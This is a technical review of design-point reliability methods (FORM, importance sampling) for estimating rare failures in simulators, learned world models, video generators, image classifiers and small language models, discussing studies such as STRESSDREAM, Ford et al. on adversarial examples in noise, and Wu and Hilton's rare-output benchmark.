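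Some jumps in g come from the physics itself. For example, a tiny change in a ball's path can determine whether it goes left or right after hitting a post. If g jumps from positive to negative there, it never equals zero, and the gradient condition for the design point doesn't apply. Softening the contact removes the jump but alters the physics. Random smoothing also removes it, but needs many runs and shifts the boundary. An analyst can instead locate the jump by bisection along a line and centre an importance-sampling proposal there, because the sampling needs no gradient.

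### Long and chaotic rollouts

In a chaotic system, small differences grow roughly as exp(Λt), where Λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and gradients grow at the same rate. For the atmosphere at middle latitudes, 1/Λ is about a week, so a small disturbance grows about 55-fold in four weeks.

Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, measured how this affects gradients. They warmed the oceans of a simulated climate by 4 °C and looked for the cooling in five latitude bands that would return land temperatures to normal. For each of three rollout lengths, they computed the gradient from twelve weather states and compared each gradient with the average of the twelve. They also compared gradients with finite differences for the same weather, computed by changing one band at a time by 1 °C in each direction.

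| Length of rollout | Angle between one weather state's gradient and the mean | Median angle between gradient and finite differences |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5.5° | 5–6° |
| 14 days | 9.0° | 8–9° |
| 28 days | 41° | 41–45° |

A downhill step at an angle θ to the direction of steepest descent achieves a fraction cos θ of the possible improvement, so the loss is 1.2% at 9° and 24% at 41°. These figures offer limited reassurance because there were only five inputs and individual angles varied widely around the average. At 28 days, they ranged from 9° to 86° in comparisons with finite differences.

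The finite-difference column matters most for a design-point search. In such a search, the weather is part of the random input u, so its effect on the gradient is not an error. But HL-RF takes long steps, and the last row of the table shows that the local slope no longer predicts the effect of even a moderate step. The failure boundary of such a system is likely to be finely folded, with many points that are locally nearest to the origin.

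Dubey and colleagues avoided the problem by optimising one segment of 8 to 14 days at a time, and removed about 92% of the warming over two years. A design-point search can't simply copy this, because a noise history assembled from segments may well cause a failure but isn't necessarily the shortest one that does. Its length is therefore only an upper limit on β. A more promising approach is to sample ordinary states of the world at some moment and search for the failures that follow within a short window. The failure probability for that window is the average of the probabilities from the starting states. This takes one search per starting state and suits failures that depend mainly on recent events.

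Rounding error can also make gradients inaccurate over long rollouts. Shu and colleagues computed the same gradient in single precision, which is common on graphics processors, and in double precision. The two gradients agreed almost perfectly after 20 steps, but the cosine between them fell to 0.79 after 80 steps and 0.48 after 320. The objective differed by at most about 0.02%, and the size of the gradient did not indicate the error.

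### Discrete choices

Many simulated events are choices between separate options. A sensor works or fails, a program takes one branch or another, a language model picks the next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a car's brakes fail with probability 10⁻⁴. With working brakes the nearest crash lies at distance 5 in the continuous inputs, and with failed brakes it lies at distance 2. If both boundaries are flat,

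P = 0.9999 · Φ(−5) + 0.0001 · Φ(−2) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.6 × 10⁻⁶.

The rare branch accounts for almost nine-tenths of the failures.

One could represent the brakes with a normal input and have them fail when it exceeds 3.72. The nearest crash would then lie at distance √(3.72² + 2²) = 4.22. But g has no slope in that input below the threshold, so a search from the origin goes to the crash at distance 5. Even if the analyst found the nearer point, FORM would give 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, nearly five times the true probability, because the failure region has a corner there.

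The calculation above instead enumerates the options and runs one search for each. The only errors are those of the searches, but ten yes-or-no choices require 1,024 searches and twenty require about a million. An analyst can leave out improbable combinations, which adds an error of at most their total probability. For a failure probability near 10⁻⁶, that total must be well below 10⁻⁶, so the analyst cannot ignore the brakes.

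When there are too many combinations to list, the analyst can draw them at random and search the continuous inputs for each draw. This adds sampling error, and each draw still needs its own search. The brake failure would appear only once in 10,000 draws at its natural rate, so the analyst has to draw it more often and reduce its weight to compensate. Dawson and Fan limit their method to continuous inputs but mention block resampling, a related extension for problems that also have discrete inputs.

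Relaxation replaces the choice between working and failed brakes with a continuous quantity, so that brakes can, for example, work at 40%. The search can then follow a gradient, but the nearest failure may involve half-working brakes that never occur in reality, and rounding them to "working" or "failed" may remove the failure. The relaxed system also has a different failure probability. The result is therefore at best a candidate design point, and the analyst must test it in the original system and correct the probability estimate by sampling.

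Text is the hardest case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, too many to enumerate. Conditioning on one text gives the failure probability for that text only. Relaxation mixes the numerical vectors that represent the tokens, and the mixture usually doesn't correspond to any text. One normal input u per token can easily represent the random choice of that token, by dividing the range of Φ(u) into intervals whose lengths are the probabilities of the possible tokens, but g is then flat in u within each interval and can jump at its ends.

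### How many inputs, how many minima

The number of directions in which the failure boundary bends matters more than the number of inputs. Dawson and Fan's test problems range from 5 inputs, which describe the starting conditions of a jet that must avoid the ground, to 1,280, which describe the wind around a group of drones. Their method samples many failures instead of looking for the nearest one, and they prove an upper bound on its number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs. The proof assumes a smooth cost function, which they say is not the case for rigid contact.

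The number of local minima grows with the detail of the scenario. A driving simulation with 20 time steps, three other vehicles and five safety rules for each vehicle can have 300 separate ways to break a rule, each with its own design point. An analyst can reduce the number of local minima by describing the scenario with a few parameters, such as initial speeds and when a pedestrian steps out, instead of fresh noise at every step. But this brings back the problem of frozen randomness, because any randomness the parameters leave out no longer contributes to the failure probability.

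Learned models can also be difficult to search with gradients. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, argue that training a model to predict the next state does nothing to make its gradients well behaved, and that searches through it may run into flat regions and poor local minima. They retrained a model on inputs perturbed to increase its prediction error. On a task of pushing an object into place, this gave a smoother search landscape with a wider basin around the best plan. Because retraining changes the model, β and the failure probability have to be computed from the retrained version.

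### Which world models qualify

No present kind of world model meets all the requirements.

| Kind of world model | Stated random inputs | Graded margin | Useful gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine with automatic differentiation | The analyst adds them | Yes, from positions, speeds and forces | Yes, apart from contact and long chaotic rollouts |
| Learned latent model | Often none | Needs a trained readout | Available, but often misleading |
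| Video generator | Built in, if it starts from normal noise | Needs a vision model | Possible, but expensive |
| Probabilistic program | Yes | Yes, if the program tracks the relevant quantities | For continuous draws, not for branches |

Physics engines come closest to meeting these requirements for robots and vehicles. Their states have physical units, so a margin is easy to write, and several engines already run in the same software as neural networks. But they lack a realistic distribution for everything outside mechanics, especially human behaviour.

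A learned latent model compresses observations into a vector of features and predicts how that vector changes. The one Agrawal and colleagues use computes the next vector from the current vector and the action, with no random input, so an analyst would have to add noise and justify its distribution. The features also have no units, so a second network has to convert them into something like a distance, and its errors become part of g. Even large learned models can be differentiated. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) compute gradients through ten-day forecasts of the weather model GraphCast, though they suspect the starting states they find partly compensate for GraphCast's own errors.

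Video generators based on diffusion, which turn random noise into images step by step, start from independent standard normal variables, so they need no transformation. But a generator that draws 16 channels of noise on a 60 by 100 grid for each of 100 frames has 9.6 million inputs, and the gradient has to pass through every denoising step of every frame. Generators that produce video as a sequence of tokens have the same difficulties as text generators.

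Probabilistic programs are simulators whose code specifies the distribution of every random draw, so they satisfy the first requirement by design. They also make it easy to write branches and loops that depend on random draws, each of which adds discrete choices. They suit systems that a person can describe in a few pages of code, such as a power grid with a list of lines that may fail. They are less suited to a busy street, because someone would have to write code for how the pedestrians behave.

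## What happened when such searches were run on simulators and world models?

Researchers who test robots, cars and aircraft in simulation distinguish three tasks. Corso and colleagues define them for a sequence of disturbances x, such as gusts or sensor errors, with probability density p(x):

- Falsification: find any x that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely failure analysis: find the failing x with the largest p(x).
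- Failure probability estimation: compute the probability that an x drawn from p makes the system fail.

In standard normal space, most-likely failure analysis is the search for the design point.

### Combining danger and likelihood

A search needs one score that combines how close the system is to failing with how probable the disturbances are. Corso and colleagues give two options. The first is the safety margin until the search finds a failure, then −p(x), so the most probable failure gets the lowest, and so best, score. The second is the margin minus λp(x), where the user chooses λ, and it is easier to optimise.

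With many inputs p(x) is too small to use directly. For 1,000 standard normal inputs it is at most 10⁻³⁹⁹, which a computer rounds to zero in ordinary double precision. Taking the logarithm of p fixes this, and the score becomes, up to a constant,

g(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖².

Its minimum is generally not the design point. Take the noise-driven linear system again, which fails if its displacement reaches 10 after twenty pushes and has β = 4.39. The minimum lies in the right direction, but λ decides how far out it is:

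| λ | Distance from the origin | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.28 | 5.2 |
| 0.52 | 4.39 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 9.11 | 20.7 |

At λ = 1 the search returns a safe run, and at λ = 0.25 it returns a far more extreme failure than necessary. Only one value gives the design point, and the analyst has to find it by adjusting λ until g = 0. Several searches that researchers have run on simulators use a fixed weight like this.

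### Sampling failures with gradients

Dawson and Fan add the cost J of a rollout to the logarithm of the density, which corresponds to λ = 1, and so sample disturbances y with density proportional to p(y)·exp(J(y)). In the linear system, with displacement as the cost, the samples centre on a displacement of 5.2, and 1.7% of them are failures, about 3,000 times the natural rate. This share depends on the units of J, so counting the failures among the samples does not give the failure probability.

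Their method aims to repair designs by alternating between sampling disturbances that defeat the current design and sampling designs that withstand those disturbances. They tested each final design on 100,000 random disturbances. For a drone formation and a power grid, two earlier approaches produced designs that withstood every failure those approaches had predicted, but the random tests still showed a long tail of failures. The failures sampled by their method predicted the worst cases much better.

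Using the simulator's gradients produced designs with up to ten times lower penalties for poor performance than gradient-free sampling did, and needed as few as half the iterations. Computing the gradients made each run two to three times slower, which could cancel the time saved by halving the iterations, but Dawson and Fan found that the advantage of using gradients grew with the number of inputs.

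The failures were not always rare. In the power-grid problem, each transmission line fails with probability 0.05, so at least one of the twenty lines in the smaller grid is out 64% of the time. The study gives no failure probabilities, and 100,000 random tests would probably miss a failure that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each test.

In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) aimed to sample from the failure distribution, which is the original distribution restricted to failures. Its density drops abruptly to zero at the failure boundary, which a gradient-based sampler can't handle, so they made it fall off smoothly on the safe side, according to the distance from failure, and left its shape unchanged among the failures. They sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that uses gradients to take long steps,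 and started many chains in different places to find different kinds of failure.

| System | Failures among gradient-based samples | Failures among plain Monte Carlo samples |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural network controller | 98% | 0.3% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 78% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander with noisy sensors | 16% | 0.003% |

The advantage per second of computing was smaller, between about two and nine times. For the car, plain sampling found only collisions caused by sensor errors. The gradient-based sampler also found collisions with pedestrians who changed course, including some who walked into a car that had already stopped. It is debatable whether collisions with a stopped car should count as the car's failure.

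These samples don't give β. The pendulum receives fifty random pushes, so a typical sampled failure lies at least seven units from the origin, even if the design point is only three units away. The samples also don't show how often failures occur, because the sampler never compares the total probability of the failures with that of the safe runs.

### A worse heatwave

In June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest brought 49.6 °C to Lytton in Canada, 4.6 °C above the previous national record. In *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, Whittaker and Di Luca (2025) asked how much hotter it could have been. They used NeuralGCM, a climate model that solves the equations of atmospheric motion and uses a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. They simulated eleven days, starting eight days before the peak, and used gradient descent to adjust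 the initial weather to raise the region's average temperature over the last five days.

After 75 search steps, the simulated near-surface temperature peaked at 38.9 °C. The heatwave was up to 3.7 °C more intense than the most extreme member of an ensemble of 75 ordinary runs. A 50-step search also produced a more intense heatwave than any ensemble member, and Whittaker and Di Luca count this as a third less computing. But each step also needs a backward pass, and they had to recompute intermediate states to fit it into memory, so the search may well have taken more computing than the ensemble.

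How improbable is the hotter heatwave? The study's loss function can't answer this. It penalises a change Δxᵢ in each weather variable by

λᵢ(Δxᵢ)²/(x_ref,i)²,

where x_ref,i is the absolute mean of that variable's initial field. If a temperature field averages 250 K, a change of 5 K counts as 2%. Whether 5 K is one standard deviation of the uncertainty in the initial weather or ten makes no difference to the penalty. The weights λᵢ, which range from 10 to 2,000, are also tuning choices. The length of the perturbation in these units is therefore not a reliability index.

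Whittaker and Di Luca compare their changes with the spread of the ensemble. The largest temperature change was 4.99 K, compared with 7.60 K in the ensemble, and for most variables the changes stayed within the ensemble's range. This is reassuring about each variable separately but not very informative about the combination, because changes that are unremarkable one at a time can be very improbable together, as the linear system's design point illustrates. The ensemble also differs in kind because it perturbs the learned physics during the run rather than the initial weather.

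A design-point version would need to fix a threshold for the five-day temperature and minimise ΔxᵀB⁻¹Δx, where Δx is the perturbation and B is the covariance matrix of the errors in the initial weather. If those errors are jointly normal, the square root of the minimum is β. Weather services already estimate such matrices to combine forecasts with observations. Whittaker and Di Luca mention, as future work, the related option of minimising the rate function of large-deviation theory, which corresponds to ½β².

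The result would still be a probability within NeuralGCM. The model omits the feedback between dry soil and hot air, and its forecasts of the real event were mostly a few degrees too cool at the peak. Whittaker and Di Luca recommend testing the perturbed weather in a conventional forecasting model.

### Steering a video world model

A diffusion-based video generator needs no choice of scale, because its starting noise u is already standard normal. If the sampler adds no further randomness, then for a given scene and sequence of actions, u alone determines the video.

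Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search this noise for videos in which something goes wrong. They use a driving model called Vista, with 921,600 noise components, and a robot-arm model called Ctrl-World, with 57,600. A vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images and video, watches each generated video and answers a question such as whether a collision occurs. The search raises

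log P(yes) − log P(no).

With its sign reversed, this score can serve as a limit-state function because it is positive when the network's output favours "no failure" and zero when it favours neither outcome. Of the searches on learned models described here, this one comes closest to a design-point search because it has a known input distribution, a graded margin and a gradient.

However, it doesn't look for the shortest noise vector, which would be very unlike the noise the generator was trained on. With 921,600 components, nearly all random noise lies about 960 from the origin, and its components are around 1 in size. A design point at distance 5 would have components averaging about 0.005 in size. Seo and colleagues show that such noise produces implausible videos in which people blur or turn into vehicles. A search that only shrinks the noise therefore ends in a region where g no longer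 measures anything useful. This doesn't affect the failure probability, since random samples virtually never land there, but FORM would base its estimate on that region.

Seo and colleagues instead use three penalties to keep the noise looking like an ordinary random draw. The first keeps its length near √D, where D is the number of components. The second shuffles the components, cuts them into short blocks and checks that the blocks have variance 1 and no correlation. The third checks that the noise has equal power at all spatial frequencies, because optimisation can otherwise introduce hidden patterns.

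They measured the effect on a small test problem, a simulated car whose steering command reverses at random in 20% of time steps. A separate network scored how far the generated images were from the training data:

| Method | Distance from training data (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 167 |
| Search with all three penalties | 172 |
| Without the frequency penalty | 172 |
| Without the block penalty | 187 |
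| Without the length penalty | 206 |
| Without any penalty | 697 |

In this problem, they could also check the results against the true dynamics. They took 5,000 combinations of starting position and steering commands, simulated each one 10,000 times, and labelled a combination as able to fail if at least one of its runs failed. The full method found most of the combinations that could fail and raised few false alarms. Without the penalties, the search produced false failures for safe cars. Picking the worst of ten random videos raised few false alarms but often missed rare failures.

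With steering, the world model reproduced 94% of the robot arm's real failures, up from 54% without it. Seo and colleagues then used the results to retrain a robot's control network, giving a tenth of the normal weight to demonstrations that the search could turn into failures. The robot's success rate rose from 39% to 71%, with twenty trials per task. On five examples of rare driving events, twenty search steps produced videos that matched the requested event better than the best of forty random videos.

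The method approximates the gradient because differentiating through all fifty denoising steps of the driving model takes too much memory. It uses the gradient with respect to the finished video as if it were the gradient with respect to the noise. Both gradients could be computed for the robot-arm model, but only the approximate one raised the score. The full gradient may have failed because of rounding errors or because it vanished over so many steps.

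The search also can't find failures that the world model never learned. When Seo and colleagues took a version of Vista that hadn't been trained on collisions and steered it towards a crash, the other car disappeared from the scene. A search that finds nothing may therefore reflect a gap in the training data rather than a safe system.

### What the penalties leave open

Noise can pass all three checks and still belong to an extremely improbable event. In the driving experiments, each step moves the noise by at most 1, so twenty steps move it by at most about 20. Two independent draws are about 1,358 apart, and Seo and colleagues accordingly describe the method as local refinement. A shift of 20 at right angles to the starting noise changes its length only from 960 to 960.2, well within the natural variation. Each component changes by about 0.02 on average, so the results of the other two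 checks would also barely change, unless the shift is concentrated in a few frequencies.

If the failure boundary were flat, the failure probability would be about 10⁻⁸⁹ with the boundary 20 units from the origin and 3 × 10⁻⁷ with it 5 units away. The penalties can't distinguish these cases. "Plausible" in this study means that the video looks like something the model could generate, which is a much weaker claim than that the model generates it with any particular frequency. In the car problem, the 10,000 simulations per case give a sense of how rare the failures are, but the experiments with Vista and Ctrl-World have no equivalent.

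The distance moved would be informative if the search recorded the shortest shift that causes a failure. For a flat boundary, the length of this shift averages β over random starting noises, with a standard deviation of 1. Seo and colleagues report only that their shifts are far smaller than the distance between independent draws.

### The case against a single failure

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) object to searching for a most likely failure at all. They argue that optimisation tends to settle on one failure, the most likely or the most severe, and so misses the range of failures an engineer needs to know about. They train a diffusion model to generate the disturbances fed to a simulator, rather than to simulate the world itself. The model learns from simulated runs which disturbances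 lead to which safety margins. They then use it to generate disturbances for smaller margins, add the new runs to the training data, and repeat until the disturbances cause failures.

They compared it with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search for a likely failure, and with the cross-entropy method, which fits a mixture of two normal densities. The reference was a set of 1,000 failures from plain Monte Carlo. For the lunar lander, with a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, this took two billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. "Coverage" is the share of reference failures that have a generated sample close by:

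| Problem | Method | Coverage | Samples that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, 400 inputs | Diffusion | 88% | 67% |
| | Stress testing | 3% | 91% |
| | Cross-entropy | – | 0% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground, 1,200 inputs | Diffusion | 98% | 69% |
| | Stress testing | 0.2% | 41% |
| | Cross-entropy | 34% | 42% |

Stress testing on the lander produces failures nine times out of ten, but they are nearly all alike. This is strong evidence against using one failure to describe all failures, but weaker evidence against design points, because the comparison doesn't include importance sampling around them.

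The lander's failures in the diffusion samples form two clusters. The main difference between them is a constant offset in the measured position and orientation, which makes the lander drift to one side or the other. When the boundary is nearly flat, the average failure in a cluster points in the direction of that cluster's design point. Two design points might therefore have identified the same two mechanisms, though nobody in the study tried this.

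Diffusion-based failure sampling gives no failure probability either. Estimating one would require the density with which the diffusion model generates each sequence, to weight each failure. Delecki and colleagues mention the potential to compute these densities but don't do so.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) estimates the probability of failure. The method draws each disturbance from a normal proposal density, whose mean and covariance a small neural network computes from the current state of the system. The weight of a whole run is the product, over all its steps, of the original density divided by the proposal density.

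This deals neatly with a pendulum that can fall either way. A design-point proposal has a fixed sequence of pushes at its centre, so it needs one centre for each direction. The state-dependent proposal pushes left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right, and a single network covers both. The table shows the average error of each method over ten trials of 50,000 runs:

| Problem | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
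|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The reference values come from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, these runs include about 200 failures, which gives the reference value an uncertainty of 7%. The 6% error may therefore come partly from the reference value.

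The cross-entropy method found only one of the pendulum's two ways to fall, as a search for a single design point would. Its estimates were about half the true value across trials, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points.

The later studies by Whittaker and Di Luca and by Seo and colleagues did not aim to represent all failures. Each study's search returns one extreme outcome per starting point, and the objection applies to both.

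### From a found failure to a probability

None of these studies reports a failure probability computed from a design point in a learned world model. The heatwave and video searches used partly or wholly learned models but reported no failure probabilities. The studies that used state-dependent proposals did estimate failure probabilities, but in hand-written simulators and without a design point.

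Computing time would not rule out an attempt on the driving model, Vista. It takes one to two minutes per video on one high-end graphics processor, so a search of twenty steps takes about half an hour. If the boundary were flat with β = 4, importance sampling would need about 450 videos for a 10% error, which would take 8 to 15 hours. Plain Monte Carlo would need 3.2 million videos and at least six years for the same accuracy.

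Choosing where to centre the draws is difficult. They should be centred on the shift that the search added to the starting noise, because the optimised noise is as unusable a centre as any failure found by random sampling. But if this shift misses the right direction by 3 units sideways, the number of videos needed rises from 450 to about 4.5 million, more than plain Monte Carlo needs. An approximate gradient can easily cause an error that large. Averaging the shifts from many starting noises would remove some of the error, provided they all lead to the same kind of failure.

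Even a successful calculation would cover only one scene and one fixed sequence of actions, with a vision-language model classifying outcomes as failures. Seo and colleagues test recorded or proposed actions and do not let the control network react to the generated video. To estimate how often an AI system fails, an analyst would have to let the system respond to the generated video and average over scenes.

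## Does the idea work inside neural networks and language models?

A neural network can also be the whole system under test, without a simulated world around it. The simplest example is an image classifier given a noisy photograph, since the noise has a stated distribution and a wrong label counts as a failure.

### Image classifiers under random noise

Suppose a classifier labels an image x₀ correctly, and x is the same image with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. The vector u = (x − x₀)/σ is then standard normal. The classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, and picks the label with the highest one. The correct label's logit minus the largest of the others can therefore serve as g. The design point is the misclassified image nearest to x₀. Machine learning researchers have many ways to search for such nearby errors, called adversarial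 examples, because an attacker could use them to fool a classifier.

If the nearest error lies at distance d, then β = d/σ, and FORM predicts that the classifier mislabels a share Φ(−d/σ) of the noisy copies. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested this formula in reverse. They measured the error rate μ in noise and predicted the distance:

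d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives d = 0.23. For small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original, more than twenty times as far. A flat boundary in a space of many dimensions is enough to explain why tiny, well-chosen changes can fool accurate classifiers, which had surprised many researchers.

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the classifier mislabelled 1% of the image's noisy copies, then used a gradient-based attack to search for the nearest error. They tested classifiers for two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some were trained on ordinary images, some on noisy ones and one on adversarial examples. Most results lay close to the predicted line. The classifier trained on adversarial examples deviated most, and its nearest errors were further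 away than predicted.

The formula predicts distances better than it predicts probabilities. In one ImageNet photograph of a panda, with σ = 0.08, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The predicted distance to that error is 0.246, and the attack found the error at 0.189. That distance is only 23% shorter than predicted, but FORM gives a probability of 0.9% for it, nine times the observed rate. A different attack on the same photograph found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at distance 0.024, for which FORM gives 38%. Ford and colleagues don't report the share of noisy copies that received this label. The errors in the test were also not very rare, since a rate of 1% corresponds to β = 2.33. The FORM estimate is more sensitive to distance when errors are rarer, and at β = 5, finding a distance 10% shorter raises it about twelvefold.

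One classifier of handwritten digits, trained on adversarial examples, does not fit the pattern. It resists small changes to the pixels, but its accuracy falls to 78% in noise with σ = 0.3, while an ordinary classifier scores 97% in the same noise. It appears to compare each pixel with a threshold, which makes its failure boundary far from flat. Choosing between the two classifiers by their resistance to small changes would therefore favor the one that fails more often in noise.

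### Measuring from the noisy images

Ford and colleagues also measured the distance to the nearest error from the noisy copies instead of from the clean image. A theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, limits this distance for a failure region of any shape. If m is the median distance from a random point of standard normal space to the failure region, then m ≤ −Φ⁻¹(P) whenever P is below one half. Rearranging gives

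P ≤ Φ(−m),

with equality for a half-space. FORM has no such general validity. In the earlier example with a thousand small curvatures towards the origin, β was 3 but 97% of samples failed. There m is zero, and the inequality correctly allows any probability up to one half or more.

For five classifiers, the measured median distances came close to this limit, which is further evidence that the boundaries behave roughly like planes. But an attack may miss the nearest error, which makes the computed Φ(−m) too small to be a valid bound. Only an exhaustive search, which is feasible for small networks, can rule out a closer error.

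Several published defences against adversarial examples, such as compressing the image before classifying it, stopped attacks from finding errors only by making the gradients vanish. The errors remained, so a design-point search on such a classifier would report too large a β. Ford and colleagues found that these defences did not improve accuracy in random noise, so testing a modest number of noisy copies of images could have exposed the problem.

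### Later work on classifiers

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, extend the half-space formula to many labels. For each wrong label i, let gᵢ be the current label's logit minus that of label i. They linearise gᵢ at the clean image, which gives the index

gᵢ(x₀)/(σ‖∇gᵢ(x₀)‖).

This is Cornell's mean-based index, so it depends on how one writes the failure condition. They then combine the half-spaces as an engineer would for a series system. For quadratic boundaries, their error bound grows with the noise level and the curvature. They report that their estimators are accurate on standard image classifiers. They aimed to find vulnerable images, a task for which plain Monte Carlo needs about 10,000 noisy copies per image, rather than to estimate one-in-a-million failures.

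*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) reports that even large random noise fails to trigger errors that adversarial attacks find easily. This can happen with a flat boundary if σ, the noise's standard deviation in each direction, is small compared with d, the distance to the boundary, however long the whole noise vector is. If σ equals d, a flat boundary gives an error rate of 16%. A much lower rate at that noise level would mean that the failure region is much smaller than a half-space and that FORM overestimates the failure probability.

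Importance sampling can correct such errors. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to guide the sampling, compares this method with FORM and SORM, and reports accurate estimates on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The method depends on the attack finding the right errors, and it can't handle images as large as those in ImageNet. For large networks, *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) used importance splitting, a close relative of subset simulation. Thales Group's engineering software *Statistical Reliability ML* offers FORM and importance sampling for neural networks, and can use adversarial attacks to find the most probable failure point.

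### From text to activations

Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so they have no design point. But the network turns each prompt into lists of continuous numbers, called activations. The last list, v, has 512 entries in the models discussed below. The model multiplies v by a fixed matrix to get one logit for each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary. If it always picks the token with the highest logit, its output depends only on v.

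A target token scores higher than each rival on one side of a plane, so it scores highest in the intersection of 48,261 half-spaces. This region is convex, so exactly one of its points is nearest to any given point outside it. A search therefore can't stop at a false design point, and there are no others to miss.

The difficulty is the distribution of v. Noise on an image is normal by assumption, but random prompts pass through the whole network before they become v, and nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution. If v were normal, FORM would overestimate the probability because the region is convex. If the real distribution has heavier tails, FORM could underestimate it instead.

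### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use a design point in activation space without calling it one. They work at the Alignment Research Center and want to estimate how often a model would produce an output too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Their method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), has four steps:

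1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the final activations. Subtract their mean and apply a linear map, so that the resulting vectors u have variance 1 in every direction and no correlation.
2. Find u*, the shortest vector for which the model outputs the target token.
3. Split each recorded u into a part a along u* and a remainder b at right angles to it.
4. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of these n² artificial activations for which the target token wins.

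Step 1, called whitening, is the transformation Hasofer and Lind applied to their inputs in 1974. It produces standard normal variables only if the activations were jointly normal. Step 2 needs no further runs of the model. The algorithm repeatedly picks a half-space that doesn't contain the current point and moves the point to the nearest place inside it. Whenever the point reaches the target region, the algorithm moves it 1% closer to the origin and starts again.

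Step 4 turns 65,536 recorded activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Because the target region is convex, the values of a that produce the token for a given b form a single interval, so the program only has to count the recorded values in that interval rather than check every artificial activation. This is line sampling with the observed distribution of a in place of a normal distribution.

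Recombining helps most when a and b contribute about equally. Suppose both are single standard normal numbers. If the token appears whenever a alone exceeds some threshold, recombining adds no information, and estimating a probability of 10⁻⁸ still takes about 100 million prompts. If it appears whenever a + b exceeds a threshold, about 10,000 prompts are enough. With a flat boundary, splitting along u* would make the outcome depend only on a, so u* would be the worst possible direction. It makes sense here because the token has to score higher than tens of thousands of others, and the 511 dimensions of b strongly affect whether it does. Wu and Hilton chose u* after trying several other directions.

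### The low-probability benchmark

Wu and Hilton tested QLD on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and English or Spanish words in random order. Each prompt had 21 to 34 tokens, each drawn independently.

They ran each model on 2³² prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution to find the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per case with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to about 2¹⁶ = 65,536 model calls, too few for plain Monte Carlo to produce most of these tokens even once.

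They compared QLD with two kinds of importance sampling on the prompts themselves. The token-gradient method computes how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit on average. It favours tokens with larger increases, but draws the token at each position independently. The random-walk method replaces one token at a time and favours whole prompts with a high target logit, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the logit only together. A simpler baseline assumes that the target's logit minus the largest logit is normally distributed and estimates the probability from its mean and standard deviation, which is again essentially Cornell's index.

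For a true probability p and an estimate q, the score is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. An estimate of zero would cost infinity, so Wu and Hilton first passed each method's results through a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. The average losses, where lower is better, were:

| Model | Best constant guess | Normal margin | QLD | Token-gradient | Random-walk |
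|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the normal margin. None of the methods is precise. Even after the fitted correction, estimates that were all eleven times too high, or all nearly four times too low, would give a loss of 1.48. QLD's advantage over a constant guess shrinks as the models get deeper. With hexadecimal prompts and four layers, QLD's loss is 2.43 and the constant guess's is 2.48.

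Giving QLD many more prompts improved its results, but they stopped improving before they matched those of the sampling methods. Wu and Hilton conclude that QLD is limited by its assumption that a and b are independent.

They nevertheless see a case for methods like QLD, because importance sampling has to find prompts that cause the output. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, finding a prompt that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating that hash's probability is easy if one treats the function as random. They also hope to train models to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to the familiar practice of training on failures already found.

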